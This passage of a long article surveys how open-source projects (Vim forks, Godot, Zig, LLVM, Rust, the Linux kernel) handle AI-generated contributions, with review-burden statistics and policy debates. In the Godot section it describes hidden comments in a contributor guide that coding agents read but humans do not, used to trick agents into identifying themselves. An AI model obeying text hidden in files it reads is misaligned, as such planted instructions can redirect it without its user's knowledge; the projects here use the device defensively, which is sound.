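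The main burden is time, including the time to write a new test. Debian 12's list of 37 Vim flaws from 2026 gives a rough idea of the amount of work, since its Vim 9.0 falls between the two forks' starting versions. Some of the flaws won't apply to one fork or the other, and people fixed some without disclosing any AI help, but the forks' developers have to check each one to find out.

Leaving the flaw open is more reasonable than it sounds. Eclectic's *Vim Vulnerabilities Fixed in Debian Unstable* points out that a web browser fetches hundreds of files from strangers every time someone uses it, whereas a Vim user has to open a malicious file herself. An attacker might hide one in a collection of code that people download and edit. The dictionary flaw is even harder to exploit. The attacker has to get a file into one of the folders Vim searches for dictionaries, and the victim then has to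 turn on spell checking for that language or open a text file whose modeline turns it on. Brabandt rated its severity medium. Users can turn modelines off to stop a text file from turning on spell checking.

A fork can sometimes avoid a security flaw by removing the affected feature. In April, *patch 9.2.0316* (Brabandt, 2026), again made with AI support, fixed a flaw in the interface that lets other programs, such as the NetBeans development environment, control Vim. A malicious server could use the connection to send commands to Vim. Few people use this feature, and anyone who compiles Vim can leave it out.

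But the flaw from the end of March let an attacker run commands as soon as someone opened a file. No fork affected by it could responsibly leave it unfixed. The sensible policy is probably to write new fixes for flaws that serious, leave minor ones until somebody has time, and publish a list of what remains so users can decide for themselves.

DeVault's stated policy is looser. He said in March that he would consider small patches from upstream "with extra scrutiny" and gladly accept new bug fixes. He didn't explain how he would treat an AI-assisted security patch, though copying one would contradict his reason for forking.

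### Who does the work?

In EVi's first month, 13 people made 86 commits to it, by LWN's count in mid-April. Vim had 214 commits from 54 people in the same period. Most of EVi's commits replaced the name "Vim" in various parts of the program, and only a handful were bug fixes and backports.

Vim Classic had patches from 18 authors. Moolenaar wrote almost half of the patches, which DeVault and his contributors copied from later versions of Vim. As LWN notes, the number of authors is therefore a poor measure of how many people were working on the fork. Its mailing list had 65 messages in the few weeks after the announcement. Old patches are the easiest to trust for a fork that refuses AI-generated code. Moolenaar died in August 2023, before LLMs were much use for this kind of work, so nobody needs to check his commit messages for signs of AI use. But there will be no more patches from him, and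 the existing ones don't fix flaws that people discovered later.

By 4 September EVi had become more popular than its developers expected, and they posted an appeal for help on their website. Only four people were working on it, in their free time, and they were struggling to keep up with bug reports and feature requests. They half-jokingly suggested a worldwide campaign for a four-day working week, and promised to look at every request and try to reply.

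That partly answers the sceptic on Hacker News. Six months after it started, EVi was active and had users, but too few developers. The 13 people in April and the four in September aren't directly comparable, since the first figure includes anyone who sent a single commit. Still, far more people will change a name in a file or two than will learn how Vim's spell checker reserves memory.

LWN compares the forks to Devuan, a version of Debian without systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux systems. Opponents of systemd announced Devuan in 2014 and released the first stable version in 2017, and a core of enthusiasts still maintains it. Devuan shows that a fork can last for years even when most people don't share its objection. But Devuan's developers follow Debian in almost everything else, and they can test whether a program needs systemd. No test can show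 EVi's developers whether an LLM wrote a patch, and the next LLM-written patch could be in any part of the editor.

### Releases and packages

DeVault announced Vim Classic 8.3.0, the first release of his fork, in early June 2026. Vim had gone straight from 8.2 to 9.0, so 8.3 was unused. The release contains the Vim 8.2.0148 code with selected fixes from later versions, mostly for flaws with CVE numbers, and some new patches that let current compilers build it. Linuxiac's *Vim Classic 8.3 Debuts as an AI-Free Vim Fork* calls it the first stable version.

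"Stable" here means that little will change. It's FOSS reports that DeVault recommended the release to early adopters, not to people who wanted an editor for everyday use. He also warned that it didn't include every applicable security patch, which is a serious concern for anyone who opens files from strangers.

FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, added Vim Classic to its package collection on 13 August. FreshPorts' *vim-classic* (2026) gives the version as 8.3.0, which was still the latest release at the time. That release came out two weeks before Matsumoto fixed the dictionary flaw in Vim, so it almost certainly lacks a fix. A FreeBSD user would have one only if the volunteer who maintains the package had added it separately.

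A volunteer submitted a package to Arch Linux's user-run collection on 26 March, the day after DeVault's essay. AUR's *vim-classic-git* (2026) builds the editor from the newest code in DeVault's repository instead of a numbered release, so it picks up fixes and any new bugs as soon as he adds them. In early April, Alpine Linux (2026) built a package from a two-day-old snapshot of the code and put it in its testing section.

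EVi is available on more systems, though in September its developers still described the packages as in testing. They package it themselves for Arch, Debian and related distributions, Guix, Nix and macOS, and were working on a package for Fedora and similar distributions. Other volunteers maintain packages for Gentoo, openSUSE and OpenBSD. This is a lot of packaging for a project with four developers, and each package adds another chance that a security fix will reach users late.

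### A user looks for a replacement

On 3 November 2026, jcarnat (2026) described in *Vim alternatives on OpenBSD* his search for an editor to use on a laptop and several servers. Vim had already annoyed him by turning on mouse support by default, and he thought it was too big, at 4.7 megabytes for the program and another 7.1 for supporting files. Its acceptance of AI-assisted code finally made him look for a replacement. He chose eight candidates, including both forks, with the help of a list of AI-free software, which is why he didn't consider Neovim.

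He writes scripts, configuration files and emails in French and English. He therefore insisted on Vim's familiar commands, coloured highlighting of code, accented characters and ordinary search patterns. He also wanted split windows and spell checking, but could live without them. His favourite addition in Vim was a view of the differences between two files, which he uses when a system upgrade changes his configuration.

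He soon found the simpler editors too limited. OpenBSD's own vi, a small editor in the style of the 1970s original, didn't seem to handle accented characters and had no highlighting, though he liked it and used it often. Nvi, a close relative, handled accents but also lacked highlighting.

These requirements help explain why anyone would fork Vim when smaller editors already exist. Vim had everything on his list well before 2020, so even the old version that Vim Classic started from has it, and a user like him would lose very little by giving up Vim9 script. Unless the forks' developers have changed the setting, he would have to turn off mouse support there too, because both forks inherited it as a default that Moolenaar introduced in Vim 8.0 in 2016.

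## Godot: a ban to relieve reviewers

Godot is an open-source game engine, a program for building and running games. It has far more people and money than EVi, but it too gets more pull requests than its maintainers can handle. Volunteers and a small paid team maintain it (Crews, *Dev snapshot*, 2026). In early March, they had 4,681 open pull requests (Cinevva, *Godot maintainers overwhelmed by AI-generated pull requests*, 2026).

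Two weeks earlier, Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's leading maintainers, had complained in public that maintainers now had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day, Kotaku reported. They already spent a lot of time helping newcomers improve their code, and he didn't know how long they could keep it up. They were considering software that detects AI-generated code, though he found it "horribly ironic" to use AI for that. They also thought about leaving GitHub for a site where people have less to gain from padding their record with such code. PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* points out that a less popular site might also put off genuine contributors.

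On 30 June the Godot Foundation, which raises money for the engine's development, announced a ban on substantial AI-generated code. Its *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) gives a shortage of reviewers as the main reason. The Foundation admitted that this problem predated the flood of AI-generated code and was "one that we successfully ignored". It also considers part of the backlog healthy, as a sign that people want to contribute and that maintainers are careful about new features. The 4,681 open requests therefore don't measure how much AI-generated code Godot had received.

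Copyright was the first reason SDL gave in April, but it doesn't appear in Godot's announcement. A Godot maintainer did raise it in the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase* as a personal reason for opposing AI-generated code.

### From discouragement to a ban

Godot already had a milder rule. Its *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged the use of AI, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI, and required contributors to disclose what they had used it for. They didn't have to disclose single-line completions in their editor.

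By April, maintainers were seeing more pull requests that broke even this rule. In *Add self-disclosure for AI bots*, StarryWorm (2026) proposed a note asking coding agents to identify themselves. The note is a comment in Godot's contributor guide. GitHub hides it from people reading the page, but agents see it when they open the file. Another project had tricked the agents behind more than 400 pull requests into identifying themselves within a month. Verschelde doubted that a trick would work better than asking openly, and on 21 April the maintainers merged a note that makes the request openly.

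A note like this should almost never lead anyone to wrongly accuse a human, which is an advantage over a detector. But, like SDL's AGENTS.md, it works only on agents that read and obey it.

In June, some users worried that Godot had become too permissive. Verschelde replied with figures, reported in Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Over the last two release cycles, maintainers had merged about 3,700 pull requests, and contributors had disclosed AI use in 47 of them (1.27%), including some of his own experiments. He also said that maintainers "mechanically trust it less" when someone discloses AI use. That is understandable, but it gives contributors a reason not to disclose it, so the real share was probably higher.

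The figures also suggest that Godot would lose little from the ban. Assuming contributors were honest about using AI, a ban on all AI-assisted code would have excluded 47 changes over two release cycles, and the new rules still allow some of that help.

### What the rules allow

The Foundation set out the main rules in June and has since added detail to its contribution page. Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) describes that page as it stood in early December:

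- Contributors may not use AI to generate substantial pieces of code. Changes of 15 lines or fewer count as trivial.
- They may use AI for menial jobs such as code completion, search patterns, and find and replace. Completed code has to match what they would have typed by hand.
- They must disclose any part of a submission that they didn't fully write themselves, whether it came from an AI or another person.
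- They may not send maintainers AI-written text in issues, proposals or comments. Machine translation is fine if a person wrote the original.
- They may not submit AI-generated documentation, images or sound.
- Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs a maintainer's explicit permission before submitting a new feature or a significant restructuring of existing code.

Godot automatically bans people from its GitHub repository for letting an agent work on its own or for "vibe coding", which means submitting AI-generated code without reading or understanding it. Maintainers can also restrict or ban an account that keeps sending low-effort work. They don't have to review AI-assisted pull requests, and a human must approve every change before it is merged.

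The 15-line threshold is hard to reconcile with the June announcement, in which the Foundation required "all code to be human authored". Suppose a contributor asks ChatGPT to fix a crash, gets 12 lines, checks and understands them, and discloses where they came from. Her fix violates the June requirement but counts as trivial under the newer page, so a maintainer could probably accept it.

A line count is also a rough measure of risk. One wrong line can crash an engine, while a 40-line table of key names is nearly harmless. The makers of GameMaker, a commercial engine, have copied the threshold but judge larger changes case by case. They call a change substantial if it is big enough to endanger the engine's stability, maintainability or architecture. Contributors could also get around the limit by splitting a long AI-generated change into pieces, and Godot's older guidelines already recommend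 splitting a pull request whenever both halves work separately. However, a maintainer would presumably notice four 15-line requests from one person in an afternoon.

The limit on newcomers applies whether or not they use AI. A newcomer who wants to add a new kind of light to the engine has to get four smaller changes merged first or talk to a maintainer before starting. Bug fixes and documentation count towards the four. The requirement is easy for long-term contributors to meet and mainly inconveniences people who want to submit one large feature and leave.

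Godot's rules are clearer than SDL's on several everyday cases, including autocomplete and documentation. They also allow a programmer who writes her own explanation in Japanese to translate it.

### Five months later

It is unclear whether the rules have shortened the queue. A drop in open pull requests would be weak evidence that they had, because Godot's release schedule also affects the count. The maintainers stopped adding features to version 4.8 on 29 September to concentrate on bugs, as Crews announced, so new features have had to wait regardless of who wrote them. Better measures would be how long a newcomer's first bug fix waits for an answer and how many newcomers reach a fourth merged pull request.

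Godot users in the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* mostly welcomed the ban. Some wanted similar rules for Godot's add-on shop. One asked whether any fork was friendlier to AI-generated code, and another expected any such fork to fail.

GameMaker adopted Godot's rules on 1 December, while opening more of its source code to users. Its head, Russell Kay, said the company wanted to keep the code "as stable and maintainable as possible", according to Kerr (2026), in *GameMaker adopts Godot's AI-assisted contribution guidelines*. GameMaker says it holds its own staff to the same standards. It has employees to look after the engine, so it depends much less than Godot on outside contributors becoming maintainers, and Kay's reasons are about the code.

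### Review as training

Like developers at QEMU and Rust, the Godot Foundation points out that AI made patches quicker to write but not to review. If that were the only problem, Godot could have left more pull requests unanswered, as it had for years.

The Foundation adds that volunteers find the tedious work of reviewing rewarding because they may be training a future maintainer. If a contributor only pastes the review comments into an LLM and sends back the result, the reviewer isn't training anyone. Volunteers then find it harder to justify the hours, and the shortage of reviewers gets worse.

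Zig's developers, whose ban is stricter than Godot's and covers even translation, had already made the same case in more detail. Loris Cro, who is in charge of community matters at the Zig Software Foundation, defended the ban in April in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026). Cro writes that a maintainer could often make a change with less effort than it takes to get a newcomer's version ready, but Zig's maintainers help anyway because most of a contributor's value comes later. Cro compares this to poker, where people say you play the person, not the cards. One contributor Zig helped this way went on to add support for the files that give Windows programs their icons, and another did a great deal of work on Zig's cryptography.

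LLM users could wipe out the gain a project expects from helping newcomers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that helping a newcomer takes a maintainer five hours more than doing the job alone, and that one newcomer in 20 stays and later saves the project 200 hours. On average, each newcomer then saves the project ten hours for the five spent. Now suppose that an equal number of people arrive with LLM-written patches, that none of them stays, and that maintainers can't tell the two groups apart. Only one arrival in 40 stays, so the average saving falls to five hours and the project merely breaks even, although the original newcomers are as likely to stay as before.

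The result depends on the assumption that LLM users don't stay. Cro supports this from experience but gives no figures. He describes pull requests that didn't compile, first submissions of 10,000 lines, and contributors who denied using an LLM but made LLM mistakes when answering questions. He calls this a misuse of the tool and accepts that, in theory, someone could use an LLM and still be a valid contributor. But he argues that betting on such people makes no sense while Zig has plenty of others to choose from.

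Critics had objected that nobody can tell whether an LLM wrote a patch. Cro thinks this misses the point because Zig is choosing people, and can learn about them by talking to them. He is partly right, since talking did expose the contributors who repeated an LLM's mistakes. But a maintainer had to spend time on them first, and a better LLM would make fewer mistakes to repeat.

Willison, whom Tsai quotes in *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, goes further than Cro. He says that even a perfect LLM-assisted pull request does nothing to help Zig gain trustworthy contributors. This is too strong. A programmer who has an LLM draft a function, then spends an evening discussing with a reviewer why it belongs elsewhere, learns something about the code, though she may well learn less than if she had written the function herself.

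The Godot Foundation's statement that LLMs "can't learn from specific feedback" needs a similar qualification. A review comment doesn't retrain the model, but a maintainer can add the lesson to AGENTS.md for every agent that reads the file, as Brabandt did for Vim in 325 lines. This saves reviewers from repeating themselves, though it doesn't produce a new maintainer.

### Studies of agents' pull requests

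Most of the results below come from the coding agents of 2025. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them and 91.0% of comparable human ones, so the share they turned down was nearly twice as large for the agent. When a request needed revision, the amount of change was about the same for both. Claude Code was released to the public in February 2025 and the study appeared that September, so it does not cover later models.

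Reviewers weren't doing noticeably more revision per request, but this is weaker evidence against Godot's argument than it first appears. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that the human requests came from the same authors and projects, so it compares the same people working with and without the tool. That is a good way to assess the tool, but a poor way to predict what happens when a stranger uses an agent to submit code to Godot.

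Acceptance also varies a lot between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five agents by type of task. Average acceptance rates were 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude and 45% for Copilot. Maintainers accepted documentation more often than most other work, including 92% of Codex's documentation requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports a similar overall rate for Codex, 85.8% of 20,993 requests. Both papers appeared in February 2026, so they too cover agents from 2025 or earlier.

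These rankings vary between studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (July 2026) found that Claude had the highest acceptance rate, even though people mostly used it in larger and more complex projects. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of projects, and none of these averages can predict what Godot would have accepted.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) has the most useful figures on review effort. It counts the GitHub reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects in AIDev, a public dataset first described in 2025. About 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review. Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments, and humans wrote the other 11,118, about one for every three pull requests.

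These figures may mean that agents' changes were simple enough to approve at a glance, in which case Godot's worry about review time is exaggerated. Or people may have been merging and closing requests without much thought. The study acknowledges that GitHub doesn't record a maintainer who reads a patch for an hour and leaves no comment, so the figures can't show how much time people spent on review.

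The reasons for rejection fit Godot's account better. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues, who sorted rejected agent requests by hand. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the program no longer built or passed its tests. Larger changes also did worse. Hindi and colleagues, who used an LLM to sort requests, found that the most common problem among rejected requests with review comments was code that didn't work properly. But most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines.

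These statistics count an abandoned request as a rejection, even if nobody found anything wrong with it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* cites a study by Gousios and colleagues of 350 human pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging. The study found that poor coordination and communication mattered more than defects in the code. If the same is true of agents, writing better code will fix only part of the problem.

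There is much less evidence about what happens after a merge. Acceptance rates don't measure whether the code breaks a year later or who repairs it. Li and colleagues found that agents' pull requests changed code complexity less often than human ones did, but they checked this in only one project. To test Godot's and Zig's central claim, someone would have to follow newcomers, some of them using LLMs, for a year or two and count how many become reviewers.

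### Could Godot manage without a ban?

Models have improved much since most of these requests were written, and some of the complaints are now out of date. An agent that compiles and tests its patch before submitting it won't send Zig code that doesn't compile. But merge rates haven't risen steadily. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, acceptance peaked at 68.2% in the third of four periods of the projects' development, then dipped slightly. Maintainers tend to become choosier as a project matures, so the dip doesn't show that the agents had stopped improving. More people also submit requests as models improve, and ten good requests can take longer to review than three bad ones that can be closed immediately.

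AI could take over some of the reviewing. Judging by the review comments in AIDev, it already has in many popular projects, and Vim's maintainers use Copilot this way. Godot's rules require a human to review and approve each change, but they don't forbid a machine to check it first. An AI reviewer could reject a patch that leaks memory before any volunteer sees it. It would be less help in deciding whether Godot should have the feature at all, and somebody who knows the engine has to make that decision. A newcomer might learn from an AI's comments, but she wouldn't get to know the maintainers, and they wouldn't learn whether to trust her.

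Limits on submissions look more promising as a substitute. Godot already stops newcomers from starting with a 10,000-line feature, and LLVM and Rust have limits for newcomers too. But Godot restricts the type of change, not the number, so a newcomer with an agent could still send 50 bug fixes. A cap on each contributor's open pull requests would prevent that, but it wouldn't help much if 50 newcomers each sent one.

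Bevy, another open-source game engine, relieves its reviewers without a ban. It holds AI-assisted pull requests to the same standard as others, but nobody has to review them. This protects volunteers who dislike the work, and has little downside if enough of their colleagues are willing to do it. If too few are, AI-assisted requests will sit in the queue for months, and their authors would have been better off with a refusal. Godot also lets its maintainers decline to review AI-assisted requests, but it bans substantial AI-generated code as well.

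In February, Verschelde proposed raising money for more maintainers. In November 2026, the Godot Foundation's *Godot Development Fund* showed about €35,400 a month from 1,829 members and 23 sponsors, plus about €243,000 in one-off donations that year. At an assumed €5,000 a month each, the monthly income would pay for seven maintainers, who would have to develop the engine as well as review pull requests. More money would help, but people can produce pull requests faster than the Foundation can raise money to hire maintainers.

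Some of that money now comes from the AI industry. CriticalPixel's *Godot Adds AI Sponsor Manus, Rules Still Ban AI Code* (2026) reports that in November the Foundation welcomed Manus, a company that makes AI agents, as a major sponsor. DeVault could hardly have taken such money for Vim Classic, given what he thinks of the industry. Godot objects to AI code mainly because it has too few reviewers, and a sponsor can help pay for more.

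### If AI-generated code were as good as human code

If an LLM could write a change to Godot as well as an experienced contributor, the Foundation would no longer need barriers against "low-effort slop", at least for code. The Foundation also doubts that heavy AI users understand their code well enough to fix it, but this would matter less because a maintainer could have an LLM fix it. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the result, but the maintainer could do that.

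Outsiders' AI-generated pull requests would then also lose much of their value. If an LLM can write the fix from a good description of the bug, a maintainer can run the LLM herself, with her own instructions and her own knowledge of the engine. A maintainer of the graphics editor Graphite makes a version of this point in *Change Graphite's AI contribution policy to a full ban on AI contributions*, where he says that an outsider's agent puts another layer between the maintainers and the code, and that some of the meaning gets lost on the way. So as models improve, Godot might lose even less by banning such pull requests, provided people kept sending good bug reports.

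The upkeep argument also holds up, but it was never really about AI. In an older post on which contributions get merged, Godot said it receives several requests a week for small features, each of which might add a few kilobytes. Accepting them all would add megabytes to every game and leave more code that newcomers have to understand and that could contain bugs. Even a flawless feature that hardly anyone uses adds to the size of games and the amount of code. This is a good reason to make newcomers ask before they write a feature, but not to care how they write it.

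The rule against AI-written messages doesn't depend on code quality either, or on how well the messages are written. The Foundation calls it "a basic principle of respect" towards volunteers, who don't want to spend an evening talking to a machine.

Godot will need to train new maintainers for as long as people run the project. However good the code is, someone has to decide what belongs in the engine, and today's maintainers will eventually leave. But that need doesn't justify a ban as broad as Godot's. The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, an open-source 3D graphics program, would allow AI-assisted code under conditions but ask people not to use AI on "Good First Issues", the easy tasks set aside for beginners. That protects the training without banning AI for everyone else. A contributor with 200 merged pull requests has already learned the engine and doesn't need to write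 16 lines by hand as training.

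## LLVM, Rust and the Linux kernel: AI-assisted code under conditions

LLVM and the Rust compiler project already keep beginners' tasks free of AI, as the Blender proposal would, and accept AI-assisted code for much of their other work. LLVM is a set of components for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run, and the Rust language's compiler uses it. The Linux kernel, the core of every Linux system, also accepts AI-assisted code. Much other software depends on these three projects, so their developers have at least as much reason to be careful as Godot's.

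Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why a program crashes when it receives an empty list. The agent finds a missing check, writes a 12-line fix and a test, and drafts a description for the maintainers. The programmer reads all of it, runs the test and is satisfied. SDL would refuse the 12 lines. For comparison, suppose the same bug turns up in LLVM, Rust and the Linux kernel.

### One fix under three sets of rules

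She can submit the fix to LLVM, which lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". She must read and review whatever the LLM wrote before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. Since an LLM wrote most of her patch, she also has to label it, for instance with an "Assisted-by" line. LLVM's developers want these labels to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM came from an LLM. They strongly recommend that she write the description herself, though she may use AI to translate or polish it.

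LLVM would reject the fix if the agent had opened the pull request on its own, because the project bans agents that act without human approval. It has made one exception, for a bot that maintains files for the build tool Bazel. She also couldn't use AI to fix the bug if it were labelled a "good first issue", because LLVM keeps those bugs, which are rarely urgent, for people who want to learn the code. A maintainer who thinks she has broken the rules pastes in a standard reply to ask why the change is worth reviewing. If that doesn't resolve the problem, moderators can lock the discussion.

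The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* requires a contributor to find someone willing to review a change before she writes it with an LLM. If she has already written the patch, she has done this in the wrong order. A contributor who doesn't know a reviewer can ask in a chat channel for LLM mentoring, where she should describe her experience and the kind of problem she wants to work on. If nobody volunteers, her patch can't proceed.

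If somebody does, she still has to replace the agent's description with her own. She must also write the commit message herself, along with any new error messages and any code that Rust's safety guarantees depend on, which may include the missing check. Rust won't merge an LLM-written patch without a test, and the guide asks her to make sure the test fails before her fix and passes after it. Like LLVM, the project doesn't want LLMs used on its easiest issues.

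Rust's developers want to know whether a contributor got the idea from a model or only used the model to carry it out. They don't care which model it was. As an example of a bad disclosure, they give a line naming Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, which is almost exactly how Brabandt credits Claude in Vim.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires much more of the agent. An agent that looks for bugs must try to reproduce what it finds, write a fix, check that the fix works and commit it with a detailed message. The document requires a fix on the grounds that an AI able to find a bug can nearly always repair it. The agent must also report anything it couldn't test, add the tag "Assisted-by: LLM" and let its user send the patch. Only the user can add the sign-off, which makes them responsible for the patch and its licence.

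A companion guideline lets kernel maintainers treat an AI-assisted patch like any other, ask for extra tests, put it at the back of the queue or reject it without a detailed review, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. A patch could therefore meet every written condition and still be delayed or rejected by a maintainer who dislikes AI.

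| | LLVM | Rust compiler | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits the fix by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden in effect, because a person must write the description | Forbidden |
| Nobody has agreed to review it | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The LLM wrote the description | Discouraged | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The bug is set aside for beginners | Forbidden | Forbidden | No such rule |
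| The fix has no test | No special rule for AI | Forbidden | Allowed if she says so, but maintainers may ignore it |
| She hides the LLM's part in it | Forbidden if the part was substantial | Forbidden | Forbidden |

LLVM and the kernel make contributors responsible for copyright compliance. LLVM's developers point out that having an AI regenerate copyrighted code doesn't remove the copyright, and they expect contributors to keep such code out, even though they may not recognise it.

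### Who uses the kernel's tag?

The kernel's rule goes back to a meeting of its maintainers in late 2025, where Sasha Levin pushed for an agreed position. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that he offered to write one down but didn't commit to enforcing it. The rule came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

Only 31 commits in that version (0.2%) carried the tag, though some contributors may have written their patches before the rule existed. LWN counted another 105 among the more than 12,000 commits then waiting for the next version, still less than 1%. By the first test release of Linux 7.2, Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, counted 706, about 5% of the total. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) gives roughly the same share for the finished version.

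The tagged share therefore grew more than twentyfold in under three months. More people may have been using AI, or more of them may have been disclosing it, and the tags don't show which. Corbet, who wrote LWN's April report and maintains the kernel's documentation, still saw "widespread ignoring of the disclosure rule" and asked his colleagues what they thought the real figure was.

There seems to be no published count for later versions, which are much larger. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, released in October, had 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, including 807 first-time contributors. Linux 7.0 had 489 first-time contributors. Maintainers then merged 19,671 commits during the two weeks for collecting new work for 7.4, compared with the usual 15,000 or so. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds,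 who leads the project, mostly credits AI tools for the increase. He thinks the expectation that 7.4 will get long-term support may also have helped a little.

Much of this may be human-written code. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in August Torvalds attributed an unusual number of late fixes to AI review, with people still writing and submitting the patches. By November he also described a growing number of patches that the tools had suggested, which people often rewrote.

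*docs*, a patch to the kernel's guide for submitters, calls for the tag from anyone who used an advanced coding tool "in the creation of your patch". This wording leaves unclear whether someone who reads an AI's comment and then writes her own fix has to add the tag. AI may therefore have contributed to far more than 5% of the kernel's changes, even if everyone follows the rule.

The tag originally named the model and its version. In July, Brauner (2026) objected in *coding-assistants* that this gave AI companies free advertising, and he shortened the tag to its present form. Corbet recalled that the longer tag was meant to help developers find the commits made with a particular model if a court ruled against it or if it turned out to introduce a certain kind of security flaw more often. He couldn't say whether the tag would ever be useful for either purpose, and he accepted Brauner's patch.

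The kernel developers gave up the records that the Software Freedom Conservancy had recommended in June. This looks like a bad trade. A product name in a log that few people read does little harm, but without it, a ruling against one model would force developers to check every commit tagged "LLM". However, so many contributors omit the tag that a search by model would have missed many commits anyway.

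Brauner wanted to go further and drop the kernel-wide rule, leaving each part of the kernel to decide what it needs. He did not want to chase people for labels. Corbet thought that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful," so the project should either find a way to enforce disclosure or stop requiring it.

### Judging a patch by its results

Another kernel developer, Chehab (2026, *Documentation*), sees no point in the tag. He doesn't care how somebody produced a patch as long as it passes his review, and he sees no more reason to credit an LLM than a compiler or a search engine.

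For a fix like the 12-line one, that is hard to answer. The program either crashes on an empty list or it doesn't, and someone whose computer has stopped crashing has little reason to mind who typed the check. The kernel has also gained from accepting AI-written fixes. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Under SDL's rule, someone would have had to rewrite each of those fixes by hand.

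The alternative may be many reports with no fixes. According to the software blog Hyrax, Torvalds complained earlier in 2026 that AI-generated reports, many of them duplicates, had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. A report with a tested fix still needs review, but the reviewer has much less to do.

But Chehab can judge a patch by its results only after reading it. LLVM's developers call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project, and a reviewer can't know that beforehand. The conditions at LLVM and Rust give reviewers some clues they can check quickly, such as a small patch or an explanation in the contributor's own words. Occasionally a patch comes with better evidence. LLVM gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation changes what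 a program does. The reviewer can rely on that proof without knowing anything about the contributor.

Chehab considers how a patch was written as well as the result. He would ban submitting unmodified AI output, except for trivial changes such as typo fixes, and would require that a human had written each patch or had "reviewed and modified" it. Even if the agent's 12 lines were already right, the programmer would have to change something to comply.

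LLVM's developers worked out their conditions in a long discussion in late 2025, *LLVM AI tool policy*. The first draft included a request that newcomers keep their early contributions below 150 lines, a number its author called "completely arbitrary". LLVM now asks them only to start small. One participant argued that people should write their own descriptions, however good LLMs become, in fair exchange for a reviewer's time.

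Another participant reported using AI out of laziness, to do something unfamiliar or to restructure a lot of code, and being less able to check the result in each case. LLVM's whole policy relies on contributors making that check. A contributor can read every line and wrongly believe she understands it, and the reviewer then has to find the mistake.

Someone else wanted a blanket ban, partly because LLVM's label for extractive contributions might backfire. Suppose a company pays an employee to add a feature, and he submits a poor AI-generated version. Two maintainers see the label and spend their time elsewhere. The only reviewer left is his colleague, whose managers require everyone to use AI, and she approves it. LLVM kept the label anyway. The scenario is plausible, but the problem is that one colleague's approval is enough, and a ban wouldn't change that.

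### Do bans punish honest people?

Opponents of bans often say that nobody can enforce them, so they hurt only the people who obey. At SDL, the programmer loses her 12 lines if she admits using AI, but she could often keep them by lying, because maintainers can't reliably detect AI-generated code, as Vim's case shows.

Disclosure rules have a milder form of the same fault. A kernel contributor who adds the tag risks a slower review or a rejection. If she leaves it out, at worst a maintainer will probably notice and delay her patch. Brauner had the impression that most people outside the core group don't disclose. Godot's maintainers admitted that they trusted disclosed work less, so contributors there had a similar reason not to disclose.

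People may be even more tempted to conceal LLM use under Rust's rules, because doing so lets them skip the search for a willing reviewer. But a Rust reviewer can check several of the remaining conditions without trusting the contributor. The reviewer can see whether the patch has a test, and can usually tell when a contributor can't explain her own change.

The argument about enforcement is therefore weaker than it seems, since it applies to nearly any rule about how people write code, including lenient ones. Honest contributors do fare better when a project accepts AI-assisted code, as at Vim, and with a label, reviewers know to look for the mistakes that LLMs tend to make.

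### Language, disability and the GHC dispute

Contributors who write poor English have more to lose from a ban than a few saved hours, because AI can translate their descriptions. LLVM allows this, and its 2025 draft called it "a welcome and encouraged practice". Rust's guide bans LLM-created descriptions and doesn't mention translation, so these contributors would be wise to ask first.

Disability is a harder case because a contributor may need an LLM to write the code as well as the description. A programmer with a repetitive strain injury who can type only a few lines a day could work out a fix, describe it aloud and have an LLM write it down. All three projects could accept the code under their conditions, but SDL couldn't, even though she had done all the thinking. A project could make an exception for her, but she would then have to tell strangers about her health to get a bug fixed.

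In 2026 a fairness argument of this kind divided the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. They were discussing a policy that allowed LLM use for purposes including research, but used the words "we strongly prefer" about human-written code. One developer objected that this treated people who use LLMs in any form as less welcome. The developer called it institutional discrimination, in the same sense as discrimination by gender, religion, skin colour or disability, and refused on grounds of conscience to contribute to a project that ranked acceptable contributors that way.

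That goes too far. Most people who use an LLM can put it aside for an afternoon, and a preference about how they write code isn't a judgement on who they are. The comparison works better for the programmer who can't type, because she has little choice of tool.

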